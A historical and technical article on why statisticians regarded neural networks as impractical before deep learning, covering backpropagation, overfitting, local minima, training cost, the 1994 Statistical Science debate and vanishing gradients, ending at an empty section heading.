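# Why neural networks were regarded as impractical statistical tools before 2012, and how deep learning changed their reputation

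## What a neural network is and how statisticians first received it

A neural network is a regression or classification model that passes its inputs through one or more layers of simple nonlinear units. The connections between units have numerical parameters, called weights, which an algorithm fits to data. The image classifiers, speech recognisers and chatbots of the 2020s are neural networks with many layers, and "deep learning" is the usual name for work with such models.

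Neural networks became fashionable in the late 1980s. Over the next two decades, many statisticians and much of the machine-learning community came to regard them as impractical because they found them slow to fit, hard to tune, prone to mistaking noise for signal, and impossible to interpret. Between about 2009 and 2014, a series of results in speech and image recognition reversed most of that judgment. But the complaints had a technical basis, and most of it can be seen in the small networks, with a single layer between input and output, that statisticians were arguing about around 1990.

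### The model

The idea fits in a sentence: form several weighted sums of the inputs, bend each sum with a fixed curve, and run an ordinary regression on the results. Three Stanford statisticians, Trevor Hastie, Robert Tibshirani and Jerome Friedman, write it out in *Neural Networks*, a chapter of their textbook *The Elements of Statistical Learning* (2009). For p inputs X = (X₁, …, Xₚ), M units in the middle layer and K outputs, the model is:

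Zₘ = σ(α₀ₘ + αₘᵀX), for m = 1, …, M

Tₖ = β₀ₖ + βₖᵀZ, for k = 1, …, K

fₖ(X) = gₖ(T), for k = 1, …, K

The expression αₘᵀX is the sum of the inputs, each multiplied by its own weight, and α₀ₘ is an intercept. The function σ is usually the sigmoid, σ(v) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᵛ), an S-shaped curve that rises from 0 to 1 and equals one half at v = 0. So each Zₘ is close to 0 when its weighted sum is very negative and close to 1 when the sum is very positive. These middle units are called hidden units because their values are not in the data.

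The second line is plain linear regression, with the Zs in place of the original inputs. The third line adjusts the result to the task. In regression, gₖ leaves Tₖ unchanged. In classification, it is typically the softmax function, which divides e to the power Tₖ by the sum of the same expression over all K classes. The K results are positive and add up to one, so the analyst can read them as class probabilities.

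Only the sigmoid σ makes this model different from a linear one. If σ were a straight line, the layers would reduce to a single linear model. The model is also nearly linear when the weights are close to zero, because the sigmoid is nearly straight in the middle. When the weights are large, a hidden unit behaves like a switch.

A neural network can represent relationships that a linear model cannot because it applies a curved function to each weighted sum of the inputs before combining the results. For example, no linear model in X₁ and X₂ can represent their product, X₁X₂, but the product equals [(X₁ + X₂)² − (X₁ − X₂)²]/4, which combines the squares of two weighted sums. A network with sigmoid hidden units would need several of them to approximate each square, but with enough units it can get as close as desired.

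The price is the number of weights. Each hidden unit has one weight per input plus an intercept, which makes M(p + 1) in all, and each output has one weight per hidden unit plus an intercept, which makes K(M + 1). The textbook's example is a digit-reading experiment that Yann LeCun published in 1989, based on scans of hand-drawn digits and on extra images made by shifting those scans sideways at random. Each image has 16 × 16 grey pixels, so p = 256. With M = 12 hidden units and K = 10 digits to tell apart, the count is

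12 × 257 + 10 × 13 = 3,084 + 130 = 3,214 weights.

That network is tiny by later standards, but LeCun had only 320 digits to train it on. It had about ten weights for every training example, which would have worried people with a conventional statistical education.

### Fitting the weights

Training means choosing the weights so that the outputs match the known answers. The usual yardstick for regression is the sum of squared errors,

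R(θ) = Σᵢ Σₖ (yᵢₖ − fₖ(xᵢ))²,

where θ stands for all the weights together, xᵢ is the i-th training example and yᵢₖ is the correct value of output k for that example. In linear regression there is an exact formula for the minimum. A neural network has no such formula, so training creeps towards a good fit. The algorithm works out, for every weight, how the error would change if that weight grew slightly. It then moves each weight a little in the direction that lowers the error:

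new weight = old weight − γ × (derivative of R with respect to that weight).

The learning rate, γ, sets the size of the step. After each step, the algorithm recomputes the derivatives and moves again, until the analyst stops it.

Getting the derivatives one at a time would be ruinous. Nudging each of 3,214 weights separately and recomputing the error would take 3,214 runs through the network for a single step. Backpropagation gets them all from two sweeps. In the forward sweep the algorithm holds the weights fixed and computes the hidden values and the predictions. Comparing predictions with targets gives an error term δₖ for each output. In the backward sweep it passes these terms back along the same connections, so that each hidden unit receives an error term of its own:

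sₘ = σ′(α₀ₘ + αₘᵀx) × Σₖ βₖₘ δₖ.

The error for a hidden unit, sₘ, is a weighted sum of the output errors multiplied by the slope of the sigmoid at the unit's current input. The weight on each output error is the one that connects the hidden unit to that output. Each derivative is then the product of two known numbers, δₖ × zₘ for a weight in the upper layer and sₘ × xₗ for a weight in the lower one. The method applies the chain rule and keeps careful track of the intermediate values. With more hidden layers, the backward step repeats.

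A network with one input, one hidden unit and one output is small enough to calculate by hand. Let the input and the target both be 1, the hidden unit's weight 1, the output weight 2, and both intercepts 0.

- Forward: the hidden unit gives σ(1) = 0.731, so the prediction is 2 × 0.731 = 1.462. That is too high by 0.462, for a squared error of 0.214.
- Backward: the output error term is 2 × 0.462 = 0.924, and the derivative for the output weight is 0.924 × 0.731 = 0.676. The sigmoid's slope at 1 is 0.1966, so the hidden unit's error term is 0.1966 × 2 × 0.924 = 0.363. Since the input is 1, this is also the derivative for the hidden weight.
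- Update, with a learning rate of 0.1: the output weight drops from 2 to 1.932 and the hidden weight from 1 to 0.964, while the intercepts move to −0.092 and −0.036.

The prediction is now 1.292 and the squared error 0.085, down by more than half after one step.

The goal, however, is a low test error, the error on examples not used in the fitting, which can differ enormously from the training error. In LeCun's digit experiment, a network with 12 hidden units and a model with no hidden layer both made no errors on the 320 training digits. The simpler model has 2,570 weights and is close to ordinary logistic regression for ten classes. Because the training errors were identical, nobody could have used them to predict which model would do better on new digits, or by how much. On 160 new digits, the network got 87.0% right and the simpler model 80.0%.

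A model overfits when it follows the noise in its training data as well as the pattern, so that its test error rises. Neural networks are flexible enough to do this easily. Hastie, Tibshirani and Friedman say that one typically doesn't want the weights that minimise R, the training error, since they are likely to overfit. This is odd, because minimising R is the problem the analyst set up to fit the model.

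One way to avoid fully minimising the training error R(θ) is to stop training early. Training usually starts from small random weights, where the network is nearly linear, and the fitted curve becomes less linear as the weights grow. The analyst sets some data aside and stops training when the error on those data begins to rise. Weight decay is a more explicit method that adds a penalty to the error, so that the algorithm minimises R(θ) + λJ(θ), where J(θ) is the sum of the squared weights. A larger tuning constant λ shrinks the weights further towards zero and makes the fitted function smoother. The analyst can choose λ by cross-validation, which means holding out each part of the data in turn and keeping the value that best predicts the held-out parts.

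Even with weight decay, training may not find the best weights. The error can be pictured as the height of a landscape where each position is a setting of the weights. Logistic regression has a landscape with a single valley, so walking downhill always leads to the lowest point. A neural network's landscape has many valleys, so training stops at a local minimum, a setting that no small change improves, though a better one may exist elsewhere. Which minimum it reaches depends on the random starting weights.

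### The revival of 1986

None of this was entirely new in the 1980s. In the late 1950s the psychologist Frank Rosenblatt used US military money to design the Mark I Perceptron, a machine for recognising images. It had a 400-pixel camera, 512 adjustable weights and eight outputs, according to *Between the Booms*, a historical column in Communications of the ACM. In 1969 Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert published a book showing how little a perceptron with one layer of adjustable weights could do. The standard example is "exclusive or", which requires answering yes only when exactly one of two inputs is on. No single weighted sum with a cut-off gets all four combinations of inputs right.

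A hidden layer removes the limitation, but training the network then requires a rule for changing the weights below that layer, which affect the output only through other weights. The early units made this harder because they switched abruptly from off to on, and a step has no useful slope for an algorithm to follow. Meanwhile, interest faded, and by the time artificial intelligence became a regular part of computer science teaching in the 1980s, its textbooks no longer discussed neural networks.

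David Rumelhart, Geoffrey Hinton and Ronald Williams revived interest in neural networks in 1986 with an article in *Nature*, "Learning representations by back-propagating errors". With smooth sigmoids in place of step functions, backpropagation could train the hidden layers that Rosenblatt's machine had lacked. *Communications of the ACM* describes it as an already emerging solution that the article showcased, which seems fair because the mathematics is the chain rule.

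The people who took up neural networks came mostly from outside both statistics and the leading artificial-intelligence departments. Rumelhart was a psychologist, and Hinton had trained in psychology as well as artificial intelligence. At the University of Manchester in 1994, two of the seven members of the artificial-intelligence group worked on networks, and their backgrounds were in electrical engineering and physics. Friedman, one of the three textbook authors, first spoke at NIPS, the field's main conference, in the very early 1990s. In the interview *A Conversation with Jerry Friedman* (Fisher, 2015), he recalled two groups there: engineers who used networks to solve prediction problems and talked a lot about hardware, and psychologists who used them to understand the brain.

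Neural network researchers had their own journals, conferences and vocabulary. As late as 1997, Hosking, Pednault and Sudan noted in *A statistical perspective on data mining* that the methods and terminology of neural networks had developed largely independently. The separation was older than backpropagation. In *How We Became Instrumentalists (Again)*, the historian Jones (2018) traces it to the pattern-recognition laboratories of the 1950s and 1960s, where engineers worked on military contracts at some distance from academic statistics. By the late 1960s, he writes, most of them wanted a perceptron to predict and no longer cared whether it resembled a brain.

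### The statisticians' first reading

Many statisticians who looked at neural networks saw little new in them. Bradley Efron and Trevor Hastie, in *Computer Age Statistical Inference, Student Edition*, recall the knee-jerk response as "What's the big deal?" A network was one more nonlinear model, not very different from other generalisations of the linear model. Efron and Hastie were writing long afterwards and may have remembered the response as blunter than it was, but statisticians were publishing much the same view in the 1990s. Ripley (1994), in *Neural Networks and Related Methods for Classification*, placed networks within a class of flexible nonlinear regression methods. He also noted that networks were widely used for classification, while the statisticians' own nonlinear methods were much less widely known.

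Much of the vocabulary does translate directly:

| Neural-network term | Statistical counterpart |
|---|---|
| Weights | Parameters, coefficients |
| Training, learning | Fitting, estimation |
| Weight decay | The penalty in ridge regression |
| Softmax output | The transformation in multinomial logistic regression |
| Radial-basis-function network | Kernel regression |
| Unsupervised learning rules | Cluster analysis |

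The closest relative was projection pursuit regression, which Friedman and Werner Stuetzle had published in 1981. Its formula is

f(X) = Σₘ gₘ(ωₘᵀX).

Like projection pursuit, a neural network forms weighted sums of the inputs, passes each sum through a curve and adds up the results. Projection pursuit uses a smoothing method to estimate the shape of each curve, gₘ, from the data, whereas in a network every curve is a sigmoid and the data determine only its height, steepness and position. Because a sigmoid is much simpler than a free-form curve, a network needs more of them, perhaps 20 or 100 where projection pursuit uses 5 or 10. By 1991 researchers were comparing the two methods at NIPS, in *A Comparison of Projection Pursuit and Neural Network Regression Modeling*.

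So the deflationary reading was right about the formula, but that did not settle whether the model was useful. The kinship with projection pursuit is a little embarrassing for statistics, because the field had an equivalent model five years before the *Nature* article and made little use of it. Hastie, Tibshirani and Friedman suggest that it needed more computing power than most people had in 1981. Neural networks also took a lot of computing to fit, but engineers fitted them anyway.

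Bishop (1996), writing from a neural-computing group at Aston University, agreed that networks extended conventional techniques of pattern recognition. He concluded that people who used them should learn statistics, because many of their common mistakes came from ignorance of its basic principles.

### The 1994 discussion

The fullest record of what statisticians thought at the time is in the February 1994 issue of *Statistical Science*. In *Neural Networks*, Cheng and Titterington (1994) aimed to explain the subject to statisticians, show how it related to their own methods, and encourage joint research. They described the architecture and training rule of three families of model and commented on each from a statistical perspective. Perceptrons, from the single unit up to the multilayer networks described above, were close to discriminant analysis and regression. They connected Hopfield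 networks, whose units feed back into one another, with probability models from statistical physics. The third family, associative memories with unsupervised training, resembled cluster analysis.

The review was 29 pages long, and the comments and rejoinder added another 24. The commentators included Amari (1994), in *Comment*, and Andrew Barron, who discussed the problem of computation.

In *Comment*, Elie Bienenstock and Stuart Geman asked why, if neural networks were variations on well-known statistical themes, they were so much more popular than the originals. The Department of Defense and much of industry were interested, and the field was drawing top science students while statistics departments complained that they could not find good ones. Bienenstock and Geman thought that some of the reasons for this popularity rested on misconceptions.

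One objection was to the comparison with brains. They granted that building machines with a measure of human intelligence is a nearly irresistible project, but said that artificial neural networks "are hardly neural". Almost all of the brain's major pathways run in both directions, whereas these networks only feed forward, and real synapses change by far more complicated rules than gradient steps.

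They attributed another part of the appeal to presentation. They described a radial-basis-function network as a kernel method for regression and the two-layer perceptron as a particular nonlinear regression model, each accompanied by a picture. They also suggested that "Boltzmann machine" is a catchier name than "semiparametric estimation via maximum likelihood." The joke is somewhat rueful, since it is aimed at statistics as much as at neural networks.

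Their more serious doubt was whether a general-purpose network could find the hidden regularities in any problem by itself. They said that good performance on new cases depends almost entirely on whether the training examples are representative and whether the model happens to suit the problem. Handwritten digits were a special case, with few classes and very large training sets, and even there simple nearest-neighbour methods, which copy the label of the most similar known example, did about as well. For harder tasks, such as recognising objects from any angle, they expected little from learning alone. They also thought people tended to exaggerate the successes, since there were still rather few industrial applications after about ten years of intense activity. Still, they called the field's effect on science very positive, because it had brought physicists, biologists and computer scientists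 to work on statistical problems and had publicised what statistics could do.

In the comment printed directly after theirs, the Berkeley statistician Leo Breiman described how he had changed his mind. The hype about imitating the brain had put him off at first and reminded him of the publicity for artificial intelligence a decade or two before. Then he spent five years going to neural-network meetings, refereeing papers and talking to practitioners, and found that the largest group among them had no particular attachment to neural networks. They worked on speech and handwriting, with complex data and sample sizes from ten thousand to ten million, and they used whatever predicted best, including the decision-tree method that Breiman and Friedman had helped to create.

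Breiman was impressed by how neural-network practitioners judged their work. He wrote that a statistician who analyses data first has to answer the question "what's your data model?", meaning the random mechanism that supposedly produced the data, whereas a neural-network practitioner is asked "what's your accuracy?" Practitioners judged new methods by their error rates on known data sets. Breiman even thought it fortunate that they had no formal statistical training, since they felt no compulsion to play what he called the futile games of modelling data.

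He also complained that the old brain vocabulary still misled outsiders, and that hardly anyone was studying systematically which methods worked better in which circumstances. But his sympathies were clear, and Breiman (2001) later based a famous polemic about two cultures of statistical modelling on the same contrast.

Breiman was not very representative of statisticians. Jones calls him a renegade, and he had worked as a consultant on pollution forecasts and ship recognition, where the whole job was prediction. Friedman had come to statistics from a particle-physics laboratory. He thought it wonderful that the people at NIPS let algorithms drive their work, and he kept going back throughout the 1990s. Statisticians tended to find Friedman's work puzzling, and one of them, Colin Mallows, told him after a talk that it was fascinating, "but it's not statistics".

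Other statisticians dissented too. Efron had argued in 1979 that the computer changed what counted as a simple theory. In 1993 John Chambers of Bell Labs called for a "greater statistics" that would learn from data in any way that worked, and warned that the field's mathematical insularity was limiting its influence. Neither was arguing for neural networks in particular, but both wanted a statistics that would have had room for them. Some statisticians were curious about the networks themselves. In *Neural nets vs. regression models* (2019), Andrew Gelman remembers asking Radford Neal in about 1994 whether the network models in Neal's doctoral thesis could be tried on sample survey data.

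Some of the disagreement came from the different kinds of data each side was used to. Friedman recalled trying to explain to machine-learning researchers why the closest possible fit to the training data does not necessarily give the best predictions, which some of them found hard to grasp. In a medical study or an opinion survey this is close to obvious, because two people with identical measurements can have different outcomes, and a model that reproduces every outcome exactly must have memorised some random variation. But the machine-learning researchers were mostly working on problems with very little noise. A person can tell a chair from a table every time, so an algorithm that never errs must exist, and Friedman conceded that for such problems fitting the training data as closely as possible was the right strategy.

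## Why training was slow and rarely gave the same answer twice

People who tried a neural network around 1990 first had to wait for it, sometimes for days. Each pass through the training data uses every connection for every case, so the work grows in proportion to

N × p × M × L,

where N is the number of training cases, p the number of inputs, M the number of hidden units and L the number of passes. With 1,000 cases, 10 inputs, 10 hidden units and 1,000 passes, that comes to 100 million operations. A linear regression on the same data takes roughly N × p², or 100,000.

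Yann LeCun's group at Bell Laboratories (he then spelled his name Le Cun) published enough detail for a fuller calculation. In 1989 Le Cun, Boser and colleagues, in *Handwritten Digit Recognition with a Back-Propagation Network*, described a network for reading the digits in US postal codes. It was a convolutional network, which applies the same small sets of weights at every position in the image, so it had 98,442 connections but only 2,578 separate weights. Sharing weights doesn't save computing time, because the algorithm still has to work through every connection. With 9,840 training digits and 30 passes, the count is

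9,840 × 98,442 × 30 ≈ 29 billion uses of a connection.

Each use of a connection takes about three multiplications, one in the forward sweep and two in the backward sweep, or about 90 billion in total. The group's workstation, a SUN SPARCstation 1, took about three days to do them, or some 340,000 multiplications per second. Once trained, the network could classify more than 30 digits per second on a signal-processing chip. A related network from the same year also took three days to train, and a laptop of the early 2020s repeated that training in about 90 seconds.

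Le Cun and colleagues were pleased with these figures. They thought 30 passes was remarkably few and attributed this to the redundancy of real data, in which many digits look alike. But they were engineers building one system for one large customer. An analyst with an ordinary data set also had to choose the number of hidden units and the strength of the weight decay. Trying three values of each and scoring every combination by ten-fold cross-validation takes 90 fits, or about nine months at three days per fit.

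Few statisticians had problems that large, and small networks took minutes or hours to train. Still, *A statistical perspective on data mining* observed in 1997 that fitting a single data-mining model often took days of computer time. In *Learning Algorithms for Classification*, LeCun, Jackel and colleagues at Bell Laboratories compared several kinds of digit classifier and reported training time and memory as well as accuracy.

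### Why so many passes

Training takes many passes because one learning rate has to suit every direction in the error landscape. Suppose that near a minimum the error is

E = ½(100u² + v²),

where u and v are the distances from the minimum in two directions. A gradient step with learning rate γ multiplies u by (1 − 100γ) and v by (1 − γ). If γ is above 0.02, u grows with every step and training blows up. At γ = 0.01, one step removes u completely but takes only 1% off v, which then needs 459 steps to fall to a hundredth of its starting value. The landscape is a long ravine with steep sides, and the steepness of the sides limits the speed along the floor.

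Badly scaled inputs produce ravines like this. Derivatives in the lower layer are proportional to the inputs, so an income of 30,000 gives a derivative a thousand times larger than an age of 30. The curvature depends on the square of the input, so it differs by a factor of a million.

Statisticians' standard remedy for ravines was Newton's method, which they use to fit logistic regressions. It rescales every direction using second derivatives, but it needs one for every pair of weights, and the 3,214-weight digit network described earlier has more than ten million pairs. Conjugate-gradient and quasi-Newton methods get part of the benefit without computing those derivatives, and for small networks they were usually a better choice than plain gradient steps.

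### Where the many minima come from

Training was slow, and the answer it produced was not unique. Some of a network's many minima are harmless copies of one another. Swapping two hidden units, along with all their connections, leaves the predictions unchanged. So does reversing the sign of every weight into a hidden unit and adjusting the output weight and intercept to compensate, because σ(−v) = 1 − σ(v). A network with 12 hidden units therefore has 12! × 2¹², or about two trillion, settings of the weights that compute the same function.

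Other minima compute different functions. For example, a network with two hidden units, each able to fit one bend, might be trained on a curve with three bends. Depending on the starting weights, the units may end up fitting the first and second bends or the second and third. To switch from one arrangement to the other, the network would have to stop fitting a bend it already fits. That raises the error, so an algorithm that only takes steps that lower the error will stay where it is.

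The starting weights have to be small and random. If all the hidden units start with identical weights, they receive identical derivatives and remain identical, so the network behaves as if it had a single hidden unit. Large starting weights put many units on the flat ends of the sigmoid, whose slope is 0.25 in the middle but only 0.0066 at v = 5. If a unit starts there, its weights change nearly forty times more slowly, and it may never become useful.

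Scaling the inputs changes the answer as well as the speed of training. Someone who records a mass in grams instead of kilograms needs a coefficient a thousand times smaller to get the same effect, so the weight-decay penalty on that input almost disappears. Weight decay adds a quadratic penalty centred on zero to the error function, which can remove some of its minima, and adding hidden units gives the algorithm more weights to adjust. Two careful analysts with the same data could therefore get different fits if they chose different starting weights, units of measurement, numbers of hidden units or penalties.

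Hastie, Tibshirani and Friedman ran a simulation to isolate the effect of the starting weights. They generated 100 training cases from the sum of two sigmoids and added noise, so a network with two hidden units could represent the true function exactly. They fitted such a network from ten random starts, with a small amount of weight decay, and measured the error on 10,000 new cases. The best fits came close to the lowest error that the noise allowed, but two of the ten did no better than a linear model.

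This is an awkward result for a method whose whole advantage over linear regression is its flexibility. The training algorithm missed the good solution one time in five, even though the model was exactly right for the data. In further runs with much stronger weight decay, networks with one to ten hidden units did well. An analyst with real data would have had to find the right amount of weight decay by cross-validation, which would have required many more fits.

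### One network, 25 starting points

The Oxford statistician Brian Ripley showed that training the same network on the same data could give different results depending on the starting weights. In *Can Statistical Theory Help Us Use Neural Networks Better?* (1997), he fitted a network with one input and eight hidden units to 100 noisy points scattered around a smooth curve, first from one set of starting weights and then from 25. The runs ended in quite a few different local minima. The fitted curves differed visibly but matched the data about equally well, so the fit to the data gave no good reason to prefer one over another.

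Ripley wrote that "almost no two people" who fit a neural network to the same data will get the same curve, whereas everyone who fits a polynomial of a given degree will. He also computed the standard error bands that statisticians normally draw around a fitted curve and found them misleadingly narrow. The usual calculation treats the model as linear in its weights near the solution, an approximation he judged too inaccurate for neural networks. It also leaves out the other minima that training could have reached.

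His second example used two urine measurements from each of 21 patients with one of three known types of Cushing's syndrome, a hormonal disorder. A network with three hidden units and three outputs has at least 21 weights, as many as there were patients. Training from 25 random starts again produced many different solutions, each with different boundaries between the three diagnoses. A new patient whose measurements fell between the groups could get different diagnoses from different runs.

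Medical statisticians found this variation between training runs hard to accept. In a comparison of networks with logistic regression, quoted in *A statistical perspective on data mining*, Vach and colleagues complained that networks were "lacking uniqueness and reproducibility." An engineer building a mail sorter could use either of two sets of weights if they misread equally few digits, but a medical researcher who published a fitted model expected a colleague with the same data to be able to obtain the same model.

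### Averaging the answers

If 25 fits disagree and none is clearly best, one response is to use them all. For the Cushing's data, Ripley averaged the 25 sets of predicted probabilities and got a sensible-looking map of the diagnoses. Averaging the weights instead can fail. Suppose one fit has two hidden units with input weights 3 and −3, and another has the same units in the opposite order. The two networks make identical predictions, so averaging the predictions changes nothing, but averaging the weights gives two zeros and a network that ignores its input.

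Ripley tested the idea on fragments of glass from crime scenes, where the task is to work out from a fragment's refractive index and chemical composition whether it came from a window, a vehicle or some other object. He trained on 89 fragments and tested on 96. The second column of errors forgives confusion between two kinds of house-window glass:

| Method | Error, all types (%) | Error, window types merged (%) |
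|---|---|---|
| Linear discriminant | 41 | 22 |
| Nearest neighbour | 26 | 17 |
| Network, 2 hidden units | 38 | 16 |
| The same, averaged over fits | 38 | 14 |
| Network, 6 hidden units | 33 | 15 |
| The same, averaged over fits | 28 | 12 |
| Classification tree | 28 | 15 |

Averaging cut the six-unit network's error rate from 33% to 28%, the same as that of a classification tree, which sorts cases by a short series of yes-or-no questions. Nearest neighbour did slightly better, at 26%. On the easier scoring, the averaged network came first. With 96 test cases, five percentage points is about five fragments, and the standard error of a 28% error rate is between four and five points, so none of these gaps is very secure. But an analyst who saw the table in 1997 could fairly have asked why anyone should fit a network many times when a classification tree did as well on the harder scoring.

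In a separate cross-validation on the glass data, the error ranged from 23.8% to 31.8% across nine combinations of weight decay and hidden units. With four hidden units, increasing the decay constant from 0.0001 to 0.01 raised the error from 23.8% to 29.9%. Ripley called such sharp variation unusual and attributed it to whether the network separated the rare types of glass.

Averaging also had a justification in Bayesian statistics, where the correct prediction is an average over all plausible values of the parameters, with more weight on the more probable ones. A single fitted network is a crude approximation to that average. A minimum that fits well but is very narrow contributes little to it, because few settings of the weights lie within that minimum. Ripley noted in *Complements to 'Pattern Recognition and Neural Networks'* that Hochreiter and Schmidhuber had proposed a penalty that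 steers training towards broad minima, but they still searched locally, and he thought the penalty was better seen as an elaborate form of weight decay. He also connected the problem with bagging, Breiman's method of averaging models fitted to resampled data. Breiman had designed it for unstable methods such as decision trees, and Ripley observed that network fits with several minima might be unstable too.

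Computing the Bayesian average is difficult for the same reason that training is. Radford Neal did it by simulation, moving the weights at random through the plausible settings. Ripley objected that Neal had not checked whether his simulations had converged. Ripley also said that simple versions of the method had great difficulty covering the space in his own experiments. Neal's approach could also be slow, averaging more than six hours per data set in one later comparison, against two minutes for a method that combines many decision trees.

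Training from several starts and keeping the network with the lowest training error is an obvious alternative that takes less computation, but training error is a poor guide to which network to keep. *Single layer neural network*, a worksheet from a statistics course at the University of British Columbia, fits the same small network repeatedly to one classification problem. A solution with weight decay fitted the training data much less well than the best ones found without it, but did noticeably better on the test set than another solution with a similar training fit.

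### How hard the problem is in principle

In 1988 two MIT computer scientists, Blum and Rivest, gave a reason to doubt that a better algorithm would always find the best weights. In *Training a 3-Node Neural Network is NP-Complete*, they started from the observation that backpropagation "runs very slowly" in practice and asked whether the cause was the algorithm or the problem itself.

Blum and Rivest studied a very small network with n inputs, each 0 or 1, two hidden units and one output unit. All three units are on-off units like those in the early perceptrons. Blum and Rivest proved that deciding whether any weights let this network classify a given list of examples perfectly is NP-complete, which puts the problem in the same class as the travelling-salesman problem. No known method solves every instance of such a problem in a time that stays manageable as the instances grow, and most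 computer scientists believe that none exists.

Their proof turns a known hard puzzle, set splitting, into a training set. Given some items and some groups of those items, the puzzle is to decide whether one can divide the items into two parts so that no group lies entirely within one part. A small example has items 1, 2 and 3 and the groups {1, 2} and {2, 3}.

- Each item becomes a negative example with a single 1 in its own position: 100, 010 and 001.
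- Each group becomes a positive example with a 1 for every member: 110 and 011. The origin, 000, is also positive.
- Each hidden unit draws a plane through the space of inputs. Every negative point must lie beyond at least one plane, and all the positive points must stay on the origin's side of both. (Six extra examples, in three extra dimensions, rule out other arrangements.)

Putting items 1 and 3 in one part and item 2 in the other solves the puzzle and gives the two planes. The plane −x₁ + 3x₂ − x₃ = −½ cuts off 100 and 001, the plane 3x₁ − x₂ + 3x₃ = −½ cuts off 010, and neither cuts off a positive point. If items 1 and 2 were in the same part, one plane would have to cut off both 100 and 010. That plane would also cut off their sum, 110, which is the positive point for the group {1, 2}. So a perfect fit exists exactly when the puzzle has a solution, and a fast algorithm for training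 this network would also solve set splitting quickly.

The theorem is about the worst case. If, as most people believe, NP-complete problems can't be solved efficiently, then every efficient algorithm will fail on some training sets, but these need not include digits or glass fragments. The theorem also covers only perfect fits, which a statistician with noisy data doesn't want. But J. Stephen Judd had already shown that for some more complicated networks, even getting two-thirds of the examples right is hard in the worst case. Blum and Rivest pointed out that a different network or a different coding of the inputs can make a hard training problem easy. One of their hard cases can be solved by linear programming if the analyst adds the products of pairs of inputs as extra inputs.

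They left open the case of smooth units such as sigmoids. DasGupta (1994) extended the result to a continuous unit made of straight-line pieces, but noted that the problem is trivial for some sigmoid-like curves. DasGupta (1995) added that the difficulty comes from the number of inputs, since training time grows only polynomially with the data if that number is fixed. Much later, Abrahamsen and colleagues showed in *Training Neural Networks is ER-complete* that the general problem is probably even harder than NP-complete ones. By then engineers were routinely training networks with billions of weights, so worst-case hardness is evidently a poor guide to how hard training is in practice.

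In the 1990s, though, the theorem gave theoretical support to a common suspicion that training did not find the best weights. Andrew Barron, in his comment on the 1994 review of networks in *Statistical Science*, complained of the "local optimum of dubious scientific merit" at which training usually ends. Yet the year before, Barron had proved one of the best results in favour of networks. For a certain class of smooth functions, the approximation error falls at least as fast as 1/√M with M hidden units, however many inputs there are, so quadrupling the number of hidden units halves the error bound. But his result shows only that good weights exist, and backpropagation was not guaranteed to find them.

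### Why extra layers made things worse

Everything so far applies to networks with one hidden layer. More layers seemed attractive because later layers could build complicated features out of simple ones, but they created another difficulty. Backpropagation works backward through the network, and at each layer it multiplies the error terms by the connecting weights and by the slope of the sigmoid, which is never more than 0.25.

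Take a chain of five hidden layers with one unit in each. Let the input be 1, every weight 1, every intercept 0, and the error term at the output 1. In the forward sweep the hidden units take the values 0.731, 0.675, 0.663, 0.660 and 0.659. The slopes of the sigmoid at those units are 0.197, 0.219, 0.224, 0.224 and 0.225. In the backward sweep, the error terms are then:

| Hidden layer | Error term |
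|---|---|
| 5 (next to the output) | 0.225 |
| 4 | 0.050 |
| 3 | 0.011 |
| 2 | 0.0025 |
| 1 (next to the input) | 0.0005 |

The bottom layer gets an error term about 460 times smaller than the top layer's. With ten layers it would be about 0.0000003. A learning rate that suits the top layer barely changes the bottom layer's random starting weights, so the upper layers have to learn from inputs scrambled by a random transformation.

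Larger weights don't solve the problem. To keep the error term from shrinking, a weight would have to be at least 4, since 4 × 0.25 = 1, and a weight of 4 is enough only if the unit sits exactly in the middle of its sigmoid. A large weight tends to push the unit towards the flat ends. In the chain above, a unit with a weight of 4 and an input of 0.731 would have a slope of about 0.05, which makes the factor about 0.2, no better than before. If the units do stay in the middle while the weights are 8, the error term doubles at every layer and grows about a thousandfold over ten layers. With many units in each layer, the algorithm adds up many such products, but each step from one layer to the next still multiplies the error by some typical factor, so the error shrinks or grows exponentially unless that factor is very close to 1.

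Sepp Hochreiter identified the vanishing gradient problem in 1991 in his diploma thesis at the Technical University of Munich, which was in German and had few readers at the time. Yoshua Bengio, Patrice Simard and Paolo Frasconi independently reached a similar conclusion in 1994, in *Learning Long-Term Dependencies with Gradient Descent is Difficult*. Both analyses concerned recurrent networks, which read a sequence one step at a time and feed their hidden values back into themselves. A recurrent network that reads 100 steps is in effect a network of 100 layers with the same weights in each. The 1994 paper found that the conditions that let such a network store information reliably despite noise also make its gradients vanish.

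Networks without feedback have the same trouble with depth, and for a long time practitioners mostly used only one or two hidden layers. As late as 2009, Bengio wrote in the survey *Learning Deep Architectures for AI* that deeper networks trained from random starting weights generally reached worse solutions than networks with one or two hidden layers. This was more damaging than slowness, because a researcher who added layers waited longer for a less accurate model. LeCun's convolutional networks were the notable exception. The 1989 network had four hidden layers, although two only averaged neighbouring values, and each unit had few incoming connections.

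### The craft of backpropagation

People who trained networks for a living knew ways around many of these difficulties, but much of what they knew was not in print. Le Cun, Bottou and colleagues (1998), in *Efficient Backprop*, remarked that serious technical publications rarely mentioned the tricks that prevent many of backpropagation's failures. They set out to list them and explain why they work. The chapter grew out of a workshop at the 1996 NIPS conference under the title "Tricks of the Trade". Its main recommendations answer the problems above quite directly:

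- Update the weights after each example instead of after a full pass. If a data set of 1,000 cases consisted of ten copies of the same 100, a full pass would do the same calculation ten times before taking one step. The randomness of single-example steps can also shake the weights out of a poor minimum.
- Shift and scale every input to have mean zero and similar spread, which makes the ravines less narrow.
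- Replace the sigmoid with a curve that is symmetric about zero, 1.7159 × tanh(2v/3). Its slope in the middle is 1.14, where the sigmoid's is 0.25.
- Draw the starting weights at random with a standard deviation of 1/√m, where m is the number of connections into the unit. The weighted sum then has a standard deviation of about 1, which keeps the unit on the steep part of its curve.
- Choose target values inside the curve's flat ends, so that training doesn't drive the weights towards infinity in pursuit of a value the unit can never reach.
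- Give each weight its own learning rate if possible.

Together, the third and fourth rules bring the factor by which the error term changes at each layer much closer to 1. This reduces the vanishing-gradient problem, although the rules' stated purpose was faster convergence. The chapter also described most classical methods that use second derivatives as impractical for large networks, and proposed a few that need less computation because they estimate only part of the second-derivative information.

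One trick statisticians used, described by Ripley, was to add direct connections from the inputs to the outputs and set their initial weights from a linear fit. The network then starts from the linear model's answer and uses its hidden units to improve on it. This gives some protection against the two bad starts in Hastie, Tibshirani and Friedman's simulation.

The rules worked, but the need for them confirmed the complaint. A linear regression needs none of them, and a classification tree works equally well whether weight is in grams or kilograms. Someone who fed raw data to an off-the-shelf neural-network program could easily get a bad fit and reasonably conclude that the method was bad. Software quality also varied widely, so it was difficult to tell whether a disappointing result was the fault of the model, the program or the user.

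### What became of the local minima

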